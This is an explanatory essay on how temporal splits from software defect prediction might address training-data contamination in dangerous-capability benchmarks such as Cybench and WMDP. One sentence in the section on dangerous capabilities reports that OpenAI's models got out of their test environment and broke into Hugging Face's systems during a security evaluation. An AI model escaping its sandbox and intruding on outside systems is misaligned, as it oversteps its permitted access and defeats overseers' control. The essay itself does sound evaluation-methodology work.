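# Temporal splits from software defect prediction as a remedy for contaminated dangerous-capability benchmarks

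## Defect prediction, contaminated benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities

A temporal split divides data by date, so that every test item is later than the data a model learned from. Researchers who predict software defects proposed it after finding that their usual tests, which ignore dates, inflated the results. People who test large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) face a related problem, because a model's training data may already contain the test. The problem is most serious for tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, since developers use the scores to decide what safeguards the model needs.

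### Predicting software defects

Software defect prediction uses a project's history to predict which files, classes or code changes contain bugs. No team can review all of its code with equal care, so reviewers can use a good predictor to decide where to look first. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that researchers published about 1,585 such experiments between 2019 and 2023.

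In *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data*, Tan, Tan and colleagues built a predictor for defects in single changes, where a change is the code a developer commits to one file at one time. They tested it on six open-source projects and a proprietary code base at Cisco. Their four-step procedure is typical of the field.

1. Label each past change as buggy or clean. Nobody knows at the time of writing that a change is buggy, so the labels come from later repairs. When a developer fixes a bug, the fix deletes or alters certain lines, and the version control system (the software that stores every earlier state of the code) shows which change introduced those lines. That earlier change counts as buggy. All the rest count as clean.
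2. Describe each change by a list of numbers, or features. These include the time of the commit, the number of lines added and deleted, and counts of the words in the code and in the developer's message.
3. Run a learning algorithm that finds patterns linking the features to the labels.
4. Compute the same features for a new change and let the model predict its label.

Many predictors output a probability that a change is buggy, for example 0.7. To get a yes or no, the researcher picks a threshold, typically 0.5, and flags every change with a probability above it.

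Precision is the share of flagged changes that are buggy. Suppose a project has 1,000 changes, 200 of them buggy, and the predictor flags 100, of which 60 are buggy. Its precision is 60/100, or 60%. Its recall, the share of all buggy changes that it caught, is 60/200, or 30%. Tan and colleagues care most about precision because developers who keep finding nothing wrong with the flagged code are likely to ignore the tool.

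Both numbers depend on the threshold, and 0.5 is an arbitrary choice. A stricter threshold flags fewer changes and usually raises precision. For this reason, many researchers also report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of buggy changes flagged against the share of clean changes wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves through its whole range. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen buggy change a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve.

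A model can fit the accidents of its training data and still fail on new code, so precision or AUC measured on the changes it trained on is weak evidence of how well it will predict new defects. Researchers commonly avoid this problem with random cross-validation, usually with ten parts, or folds. With 1,000 changes, for example, the researcher shuffles them into ten parts of 100, trains a model on nine parts, and tests it on the tenth. The researcher repeats this until each part has served once as the test set, then averages the ten results. Every change is used for both training and testing, but is never tested on a model that trained on it.

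Destefanis and colleagues describe cross-validation as the standard approach since the 1990s. In *An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2017) found that 89 of the 183 papers from 2000 to 2011 that validated a model (49%) used some form of it. Its use continued with newer learning methods. *On the Use of Deep Learning in Software Defect Prediction* (2022) counts 43 studies, out of roughly a hundred, that preferred cross-validation. However, shuffling the data discards the order in which the changes happened, and Tan and colleagues found that this makes predictors look more precise than they would be in use.

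### How language models learn, and how tests get into their training data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and other text, and adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The model gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. The later stages, together known as post-training, make the model usable. They include fine-tuning on example questions with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a high score.

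Developers disclose their models' training data only in outline. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. According to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that software generated), followed by substantial post-training. Nobody outside the company can search that data for a particular test question.

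A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data end. In principle, a model with a cutoff of December 2023 has learned nothing from a web page that first appeared in March 2024. The stated cutoff is the date the developer announces, and it is often the only information the developer gives outsiders about the dates of the training data.

In this field, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Its creators tend to put it online so that different people can run it on different models and compare the results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways it can then reach a training corpus. A program that collects web pages for pretraining may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or solution write-up that works through the same problem. The datasets that developers use for fine-tuning may contain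 benchmark-like questions and answers. Some developers may also include test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

Keeping benchmark items out of training data is hard even for a developer who tries. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so blocking the original site achieves little. Restricting access to the benchmark helps, but its content may still reach a model indirectly, for instance through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

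Researchers call the result contamination, but they do not agree on what the word covers, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) first defines it narrowly, as the inadvertent inclusion of test samples in the pretraining corpus, but adds that it can also occur after pretraining and without verbatim copies. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) uses a wider definition, under which training data are contaminated if they contain information that improperly overlaps with the test.

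The most useful definition for judging a score is wider still. Contamination is any way a model gets information about a test's answers other than through the ability being measured. This includes reading a write-up that gives away the solution, even if the question itself never appears in it. But when a test measures knowledge of virology, learning from a virology textbook is not contamination, because that is how people acquire the knowledge.

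### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes that a capability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger therefore depends in large part on who is using the model. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but a user without centrifuges or uranium still can't enrich any. A benchmark measures only what the model can contribute, so someone must still judge how much that would help a novice, an expert or a state.

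*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a well-known example from cybersecurity, uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Each task hides a secret string, the flag, and whoever exploits the weakness can read it. The tasks span six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

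The model works as an agent. It receives a description of the task and some files, types commands into an isolated computer, reads the output and tries again, up to a step limit. It scores 1 if it obtains the flag and 0 if it does not. Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into intermediate questions so that a model could earn partial credit. They had an unusually good measure of difficulty: the time the fastest human team needed in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They chose contests from 2022 to 2024 because recent tasks were less likely to be in the models' training data.

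In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of Cybench's tasks without help, and no model without help solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. In November 2025 the top score was 82%, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations of AI models. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3* of the summary of its system card, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the strongest models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned more generally that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

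There is plenty of other evidence that the models' hacking ability is real. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation disclosed in July 2026. But Cybench's tasks and the competition organisers' detailed write-ups of them are public, so the score alone cannot show how much a newer model worked out and how much it had already seen in training.

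The standard example from biology is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues published its 3,668 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Of these, *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The model only picks answers and does not have to break into a computer or run an experiment.

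The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions from models of how an attacker would proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team then removed the questions that the experts flagged as sensitive. It kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set, and the two models it tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones. This is some evidence that scores on the public biology questions reflect hazardous knowledge.

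According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Laboratory work is a further obstacle between knowledge and harm. CSIS cites a trial with 153 participants in which access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage laboratory procedure, although another study had found that non-experts with a model were much better at writing a feasible protocol.

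Developers run these tests because their own safety policies call for them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes the common scheme. A company names the severe risks it is worried about and sets capability thresholds for them. It then assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. If the model could enable serious harm without further safeguards, the company adds them before deploying it.

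Findings about dangerous capabilities can greatly affect how a company releases a model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities, although the company's scaling policy did not require this, according to the *Overview* of the system card summary. Anthropic released a later model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, again citing how powerful it was. A benchmark score is only one factor in such decisions, but it is among the easiest to compare across models.

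So researchers in both fields worry that a test score reflects information the model should not have had. A defect predictor may have used information from after the prediction date, and a language model may have seen the answers to the test. The standard remedy in defect prediction is to split the data by date. Does this also work for dangerous-capability benchmarks, when the training corpus is secret and many test items have no date?

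## How random cross-validation lets a defect predictor learn from the future

Tan and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary project of ten changes, C1 to C10, numbered in commit order. C4 repairs a bug in C3, and C7 repairs a bug in C5. Suppose a developer has just committed C6, and the team wants to predict whether it is buggy. A predictor can train on C1 to C5. The team knows that C3 was buggy because C4 repaired it, but C5 still counts as clean because nobody has written C7 yet.

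Suppose a researcher tests the predictor years later with ten-fold cross-validation. With ten changes, each part holds a single change. To predict C6, the researcher trains a model on the other nine, including C7 to C10, which did not exist when the developer committed C6. The model used to predict C1 is trained entirely on later changes.

The labels also leak information from the future. The researcher collected the data after all ten changes had been made, and so labels C5 as buggy. The model that predicts C6 learns from that label, although the only evidence for it is C7, a repair made after C6.

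In *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) use "time-travel" to mean training a model on knowledge from after the moment of prediction. Time-travel leakage means training or labelling with information that did not exist at the moment the test simulates.

If the changes have dates, it is easy to keep later ones out of the training set, but keeping later information out of the labels takes more work. A researcher who trains on C1 to C5 alone may still copy the labels from the finished dataset, where C5 is marked as buggy. To avoid this, the researcher has to check whether each training change had been repaired by the prediction date, which requires a date for every repair. Public datasets often lack these dates. Bangash and colleagues looked at five datasets from a large benchmarking study and found that only one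 had any information they could use to put its contents in chronological order, and even that one had no dates for bug reports or repairs.

Researchers can safely use later information to label the changes they test on. To score the prediction for C6, they need to know whether C6 was buggy, and later repairs are the best evidence of that. Tan and colleagues therefore left the newest changes out of their experiments, between 1.5 and 6.2 years' worth in the open-source projects. Many of the bugs in those changes would not have been found yet, so the researchers would have marked correct predictions as wrong.

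Training on a later change such as C8 probably helps a model classify C6, even though C8 does not contain the answer for C6, because projects evolve. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance*, list new team members, new managers, new kinds of features and new stages of development as things that can alter how bugs arise. After a random shuffle, the training set contains changes from the same weeks as the test change, so the model learns what bugs looked like in that period. Commit time is one of the features in Tan's experiments, so a learning algorithm could also learn directly that changes from a certain month were often buggy. In real use, there are no labelled changes from next month to learn from.

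### What time order did to the scores

Tan and colleagues tested the same learning algorithm, a form of decision tree, on seven projects, both with cross-validation and in time order. Precision was between 55.5% and 72.0% under cross-validation, and between 18.5% and 59.9% in time order.

| Project | Precision, cross-validation | Precision, time order | Recall, cross-validation | Recall, time order |
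|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (proprietary) | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Precision fell on every project, by 18.4 percentage points on average. At Cisco, fewer than 14% of the changes were buggy, so flagging changes at random would have given a precision just below 14%. Cross-validation suggested that more than half of the flagged changes would contain a bug. When the predictor was tested in time order, fewer than one in five did, which is not much better than chance.

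Recall drops even more, except at Cisco, where it was already low. Under cross-validation, the predictor appeared to catch about half of the buggy changes on Linux, but in time order it caught one in 25.

Time-travel leakage probably explains a good deal of this gap, but the experiment cannot show how much, because the two tests also differed in the amount of training data. For cross-validation, Tan and colleagues trained on nine tenths of all the experimental changes, which on Linux is about 9,400. The time-ordered training sets averaged 1,608 changes on Linux and 1,118 on Jackrabbit. Across the six open-source projects, the cross-validated models had roughly six to ten times as much training data, and more data usually improves a model, whatever its dates. The two sets of models were also not scored on exactly the same changes. A cleaner experiment would train one model on the time-ordered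 set and another on a random set of equal size, then test both on the same changes.

Even when data is split by date, choosing settings after seeing the results can inflate a score. Tan and colleagues tried to recover some precision by resampling, which means copying buggy changes or dropping clean ones to make the training set more balanced. On Linux this raised precision from 38.9% to 73.7%, higher than under cross-validation, while recall fell to 0.9%. They had tried many settings for each resampling method and reported the one with the highest precision on each project. A team that adopts the tool has to choose its settings before it knows the results, so it should expect lower precision.

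### Labels that arrive late

Label delay is the time between writing faulty code and discovering the fault. It makes some training labels wrong even when a researcher avoids every leak. In the ten-change example, two of the first five changes are buggy, but the team knows about only one of them when C6 is made. A training set limited to what the team knew then has a buggy rate of 1/5, when the true rate is 2/5. A model trained on it underestimates how common bugs are and learns to treat changes like C5 as clean.

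Tan and colleagues write that bugs typically take years to find and fix. This affects the newest training changes most, because people have had little time to find their bugs. Song and Minku cite Chen and colleagues, who studied 20 Apache systems and found that typically a third of the defects from one version were reported only in later versions.

Tan and colleagues deal with this by leaving a gap between the training and test data. If the training set ends in December 2011 and the test set covers May and June 2012, the researcher skips the changes from January to April and labels the training changes with what the team knew at the end of June. The team has then had at least six months to find the bugs in each training change. Without the gap, the newest training change would be from the end of April, and the team would have had only two months.

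On Jackrabbit, a gap of 0.2 years raised precision by 14.4 points on average, and on PostgreSQL a gap of one year raised it by 15.5. The time-ordered scores in the table already include a gap, so the drop from cross-validation would probably have been larger without one.

The drawback of a gap is that it leaves out the most recent changes, which are probably the most like the changes to come. The right length depends on how quickly a team finds its bugs and how quickly the project changes. In the main experiments, the gaps for the open-source projects were short, from 0.03 years (about 11 days) on Linux to 0.4 years (almost five months) on Xorg. If bugs take years to surface, many buggy changes in those training sets must still have been labeled clean.

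The procedure also leaks some information from the future, because Tan and colleagues label the training data with what the team knew at the *end* of the test period. In the example above, the prediction for a change from 1 May uses labels that may rest on repairs from late June. The leak is small in the open-source projects, where the test periods lasted between 8 and 100 days, but at Cisco they lasted a year. This labelling would be fine for a team that runs its predictor once a year on all the changes since the last run, but it is too generous as a test of a tool that has to judge each change on the day of the commit.

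Song and Minku studied how long a team should wait before labeling a change as clean, when the team wants to keep checking whether its predictor still works. The team can label a change as buggy as soon as someone traces a defect to it. No event proves a change clean, so the team has to pick a waiting time and label as clean any change with no defect traced to it by then. A short wait mislabels some buggy changes as clean, while a long wait means the team learns only how well its predictor worked on code from many months ago, which may be a poor guide to how well it works on today's code.

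On 13 GitHub projects, the waiting time had a statistically significant effect on how closely estimated performance matched true performance. The differences were usually small but occasionally large, and they rarely changed which predictor performed better. The waiting time therefore matters less for choosing between two predictors than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

Test labels are easier to get right for a researcher who studies old projects than for a team that monitors a live one. By the time the researcher collects the data, most of the changes are years old and most of their bugs have surfaced, so the exact waiting time should matter much less. The training labels are harder, because the researcher has to base them only on the bugs that were known when the predictor would have been trained.

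Security weaknesses are a subset of software defects, and predictors of them have the same problem. Bangash and colleagues cite *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (2019), in which Jimenez and colleagues found that predictors that had looked effective enough to deploy became unacceptable when tested using only information people could have had at the time.

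### Repeating the split

The result of a single temporal split depends on the test period. Tan and colleagues give the example of a test period just before a release deadline, when developers may work differently from the rest of the year. A longer test period averages over more conditions, but the training data are old by its end.

The usual answer is to split repeatedly. In walk-forward validation, a researcher puts the data in order, trains on everything before a period, tests on that period, and then moves on to the next. For a project with five releases this takes four runs:

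1. Train on release 1 and test on release 2.
2. Train on releases 1 and 2 and test on release 3.
3. Train on releases 1 to 3 and test on release 4.
4. Train on releases 1 to 4 and test on release 5.

The final score is the average of the four scores. The procedure has no random element, so anyone who repeats it on the same data gets the same split. Tan and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, but with their gap included, and did four to ten runs for each open-source project and three at Cisco.

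Few researchers tested defect predictors in time order. *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data When Validating Within-Project Defect Classifiers* (Falessi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten years of journal articles and found 51 studies that tested a yes-or-no defect predictor. Of these, 31 used k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts, and 6 used a time-ordered method. The review found no stated reason for the choice of method in 29% of cases, and in another 26% the stated reason was that the method was widely used.

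Falessi and colleagues then compared the methods directly. They took the position of someone who has a project's past releases and must choose a predictor for the next one. They used nine learning algorithms and 14 datasets, 12 from open-source projects and 2 from an industrial partner, each with three to five releases.

1. They set the last release aside.
2. On the earlier releases, they estimated the AUC of each algorithm in three ways: with ten-fold cross-validation, with walk-forward validation, and with the bootstrap, a method that draws random samples from the data.
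3. They trained each algorithm on all the earlier releases and measured its AUC on the last one. This is the score that the estimates should have predicted.
4. They compared the estimated and actual scores, and checked how well the algorithm with the best estimate did on the last release.

This design is better than a plain comparison of two scores because it uses the last release to determine which score is closer to the truth. If cross-validation gives 70% and a time-ordered test gives 50%, the difference alone does not show that.

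Walk-forward validation did best, with estimates closer to the actual scores than those from cross-validation or the bootstrap. In 12 of the 14 datasets, the algorithm chosen using walk-forward validation also did at least as well on the last release as those chosen using the other two methods. The evidence for this second result is fairly thin, and weaker than the evidence for the closer estimates. It comes from only 14 datasets, with p-values of 0.043 against cross-validation and 0.047 against the bootstrap.

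All three methods, however, tended to overestimate. The median error was above zero for each, though smallest for walk-forward validation. Falessi and colleagues call the overestimation surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that they put the releases in order but left the datasets' labels unchanged, so a class in release 2 could count as defective because of a bug that someone found much later. But the actual scores came from models trained on the same kind of labels, so this can't fully explain the overestimation. Another possibility is that the last release of a project was often unlike the earlier ones. Walk-forward validation measures how well past releases predicted the releases that followed them, and the last release may be harder to predict.

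Falessi and colleagues compared the share of defective classes in the first and second halves of each project's releases and found a statistically significant difference in 12 of the 14 datasets. The share fell from 27.4% to 6.9% in jEdit, a text editor, and rose from 29.1% to 92.2% in Log4j, a logging library. A random shuffle mixes the two halves, so the training and test data have about the same share of defective classes. When someone predicts defects in the next release, its share may differ from that of the earlier releases used for training.

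### When the order made little difference

Tan and Falessi both trained and tested each predictor on data from a single project. A young project has no history to learn from, so its team may want a predictor trained on other projects. Bangash and colleagues asked whether time order matters for these predictors as well.

Other researchers had often ignored chronological order. For example, three releases from three projects, dated 2008, 2009 and 2010, form six training and test pairs if each release is used to predict each of the others. In three of those pairs, the model trains on a later release than the one it predicts.

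Bangash and colleagues sorted the releases of 14 open-source projects, dated from November 1999 to February 2009, into six-month periods. They placed a dividing line between two periods, trained on the releases before it and tested on the releases after it. They repeated this for every possible position of the line, in four configurations.

| Configuration | Training data | Test data | A use that Bangash and colleagues suggest |
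|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-constant | A fixed number of periods before the line | The same number of periods after it | Comparing prediction methods |
| Increasing-constant | Everything before the line | A fixed number of periods after it | Testing the next release against the whole past |
| Constant-increasing | A fixed number of periods before the line | Everything after it | Starting afresh after a release that changed the whole system |
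| Increasing-increasing | Everything before the line | Everything after it | Comparing prediction methods, or testing against the whole past |

The increasing-constant configuration with a test set of one period is close to walk-forward validation. In all four configurations, Bangash and colleagues skipped the first period after the dividing line to give people time to find the bugs in the training releases, as in Tan's experiments, and to make it less likely that a training label depends on something that happened during the test period. They write that the skipped period should ideally be as long as it takes to report and fix a bug.

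They tested five prediction methods and looked mainly at the F-score (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The scores varied widely with the position of the line. For one method, the F-score was above 0.8 at one position and about 0.35 at the next, six months later. A researcher who tested only at the first position would have drawn a very different conclusion from one who tested only at the second.

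On average, though, testing in time order hardly lowered the scores. The five methods' mean F-scores were 0.005 to 0.044 lower than under cross-validation on the same data, and the effect sizes were small or negligible on all four of Bangash and colleagues' measures. One method's AUC even rose, from 0.468 to 0.553. The best method stayed first in all four configurations, but the one that came last under cross-validation rose to second in two of them.

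The effect was much smaller than in Tan's experiments, probably because the later data came from other projects. Later changes to a project can help a model predict that project's earlier bugs, but later releases of a different project are likely to help much less. If this is right, the harm from future data depends on how closely they resemble the test items, which can't be determined from dates alone.

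The experiment also left one of the two leaks in place. Its dataset had release dates but no repair dates, and Bangash and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may therefore contain later knowledge. The comparison shows the effect of removing later releases from the training data, but not the effect of also removing later knowledge from the labels.

Bangash and colleagues caution that time seems to be only one factor in the swings, and that noise in the data, the type of project or the prediction methods may also have contributed. F-scores for prediction across projects also vary widely under cross-validation, which ignores dates. Their standard deviations are 0.13 to 0.18, compared with less than 0.1 in the time-ordered tests.

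### The case for random sampling

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues were worried about a different problem. Defect datasets are often so small that an estimate depends on luck. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten defective modules for each feature the model uses. Of 101 public datasets, 78 had fewer.

They show the danger with JM1, a NASA dataset with 21 features. They drew a sample of 300 modules, 63 of them defective, which gives three defective modules per feature. When they repeated the same cross-validation experiment 100 times, the AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. With 1,000 modules and ten defective modules per feature, it stayed between 0.69 and 0.70.

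Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' remedy is the out-of-sample bootstrap. From a dataset of *N* items, the researcher draws *N* times at random, putting each item back before the next draw. Some items come up several times and others never. The chance that a given item never comes up is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which is close to 1/*e*, or 36.8%, unless *N* is very small. The researcher trains a model on the items that came up and tests it on the ones that did not. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues did this 100 times and averaged the results.

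To compare 12 such methods, they drew a sample from each of 18 datasets and used the remaining items as unseen data. They estimated a model's performance from the sample alone, checked the estimate against the unseen data, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The out-of-sample bootstrap had the best balance of accuracy and stability. A single random split into training and test sets was the worst method, and its estimates had 46% to 229% more bias and 53% to 863% more variance than those of the best methods.

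The unseen data were a random selection from the same dataset, so a method that ignores time was at no disadvantage. To address this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller group of projects, with the next release of the software as the unseen data. The out-of-sample bootstrap still gave a good balance.

Falessi and colleagues found the opposite, with the bootstrap making the largest errors of their three methods. But the two results conflict less than they seem. All 12 methods that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared ignore the order of the data, so their result is about which of those methods is best. In their extra experiment, they trained on one release and tested on the next, but walk-forward validation needs at least two past releases. Falessi and colleagues had at least two for every project. They point out that for a project like Tomcat, with only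 one release in the data, a method that ignores order is the only option.

A researcher with several dated releases should train on the earlier ones and test on the later ones. A researcher with only one release can use the bootstrap, but should expect the predictor to do worse on the next release. Chance can distort the score in either case. A temporal split often leaves only a few test items, so its score can be far off even without leakage.

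### Drops with other causes

A realistic test usually differs from a convenient one in several ways at once, but people are quick to attribute the whole drop in performance to time. They can easily overlook a difference in the share of buggy items.

Suppose a predictor flags half of all buggy changes and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. A researcher tests it on 1,000 changes, 400 of them buggy. It flags 200 buggy changes and 60 clean ones, so its precision is 200/260, or about 77%. The researcher then tests it on 1,000 changes from daily work, only 20 of them buggy. It flags 10 buggy changes and 98 clean ones, so its precision drops to 10/108, or about 9%.

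The drop in precision comes entirely from the rarity of bugs. No future information was involved, and the predictor tells buggy changes from clean ones as well as it did before. Its recall is still 50%, and its AUC would not change, because AUC compares one buggy change with one clean change and ignores how many there are of each. The drop is a problem for the people who have to check the flagged changes, but a temporal split would not reveal or fix it. Predictors of security weaknesses are especially prone to this drop, because security weaknesses are even rarer than bugs in general.

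Changes in the share of defects over time may explain part of what Bangash and colleagues saw. In their data, the F-score, which depends on that share, varied a lot from period to period while the AUC was fairly stable, as one would expect if the share were changing. They tested this explanation by randomly removing clean items until there were as many clean items as defective ones. The results remained unstable, and the AUC varied more than before. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive because removing items also left them with less data.

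A drop in score is good evidence of time-travel leakage only if the two tests are otherwise alike, with the same number of training items, the same share of defects and, where possible, the same test items. None of these experiments meets all three conditions. Realistic time order usually lowered the scores, but the size of the drop in any one experiment is a poor guide to how much the future data contributed.

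### Old code in new releases

Many classes pass from one release to the next with few or no changes, so a model trained on releases 1 to 3 may be tested on much of the same code in release 4. Even though this split is chronological and leaks no information from the future, the model can score well on an old class by repeating the label it learned for it. Such a score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new code.

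Whether this raises the score depends on whether classes keep their labels from one version to the next. In the data that Bangash and colleagues used, Camel 1.4 has 872 classes, 17% of them defective, and Camel 1.6 has 965, with 19% defective. If mostly the same classes are defective in both versions, a model could score well by memorizing labels. In Xalan, however, the defective share rises from 46% of 885 classes in version 2.6 to 99% of 909 in version 2.7, so a model that repeated the old labels would mark hundreds of defective classes as clean.

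A team that wants to predict bugs in its next release can reasonably use its record of which parts of the old code had bugs. But the resulting score is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of how well the predictor performs on code it has never seen. Separate scores for new and carried-over classes would show this.

A stricter approach is to keep related items apart. Bangash and colleagues excluded a release from the test set if the model had trained on another release of the same project. This keeps old classes from that project out of the test set, but it also excludes a lot of data. At some positions of the dividing line, no test data remained, so they had to drop those splits.

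## What carries over from defect prediction to language models

The argument against random cross-validation has four steps.

1. The test stands in for a real situation in which some information does not exist yet.
2. Random shuffling puts some of that information into the training data.
3. The extra information raises the score.
4. All of the extra information is from after the prediction date, so a temporal split removes it.

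Nobody seems to have checked these steps one by one for dangerous-capability benchmarks, so the comparison has to draw on both literatures. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, a study of language models that look for security weaknesses in code. They object to "time travel" in earlier datasets, where a random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. For their own dataset, they sorted functions by commit date, used the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together.

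"Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?" splits only its fine-tuning dataset, PrimeVul, by date. This can't keep test functions out of the data the models were pretrained on. StarCoder2 had an F-score of 68.3% when fine-tuned and tested on the older BigVul dataset, and 18.1% when fine-tuned and tested on PrimeVul. But PrimeVul also has many corrected labels, no duplicates and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, so the dates may account for little of the difference.

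Software engineers who work with language models already sometimes use dates to address contamination. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 58 of 177 papers discussed contamination, and that some of those used test data created after the model's training cutoff.

### Information the model should not have

The first three steps carry over in a weaker form: information that would be unavailable in the simulated situation *can* raise the score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide written mainly for biomedical researchers, states the general principle that leakage occurs when a model's development uses information that is unavailable for the target prediction. What counts as unavailable depends on the intended use, so no fixed list of forbidden data is enough.

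The evaluator has to say what situation the test represents. For a hacking test, it might be an attacker who uses the model against a system whose weakness nobody has described publicly. No write-up of that weakness exists, so if the model has read write-ups of the test tasks, its score overestimates what it could do for this attacker.

A researcher who shuffles a defect dataset knows that later changes are in the training set, whereas someone evaluating a language model usually knows only that the answers could be in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers do not track or disclose contamination. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it covered.

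Leaked answers can raise scores. In one experiment in *Chasing Shadows*, adding even part of the test set to the fine-tuning data significantly inflated the results. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly perfect.

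Exposure doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a training run and found that the model forgot much of the material as training went on, although the effect was still detectable for questions it had been trained on 144 times. In one experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), fine-tuning on leaked items lowered accuracy on them by 18 points. An evaluator who finds a test in the training data therefore has reason to doubt the score but doesn't know how far off it is.

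Leaked partial information can help a model nearly as much as the full answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this for forecasts scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Suppose a model without leaked information would give 60% to an event that then happens. Its error is 0.4², or 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.2², or 0.04. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the error, so even *w* = 0.3 removes 51%.

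The formula does not apply to a hacking task that is scored 0 or 1. Something similar probably happens there, because a capable model may need only a vague memory of which component is vulnerable to solve it.

### One finished model, one division of the items

Training a defect predictor takes little compute, so a researcher can retrain it for every split, as in walk-forward validation. The evaluator of a language model gets a finished model with a single training cutoff, and so can split the test items only once, into those from before the cutoff and those from after it.

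A single language model has only one training cutoff, so evaluators can't measure how much its result depends on the position of the split. That dependence can be large. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tested a model that ranked lines of code by how soon someone would remove them, and its scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs, where 0.5 is chance. The paper recommends testing at several cutoffs and reporting the spread.

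The evaluator also can't use the best control, which is to keep the amount of training data equal. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) does this by also training on shuffled sets of the same size as the time-ordered ones, so that the remaining gap comes from the order alone. Almost no evaluator can do the equivalent for a language model, which would be to train it a second time without the leaked items.

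Testing several models with different training cutoffs restores some of the repetition found in defect prediction, since the same item can fall before one model's cutoff and after another's. But the models will also differ in size and training methods, so their results can't be treated as repeated runs of one procedure.

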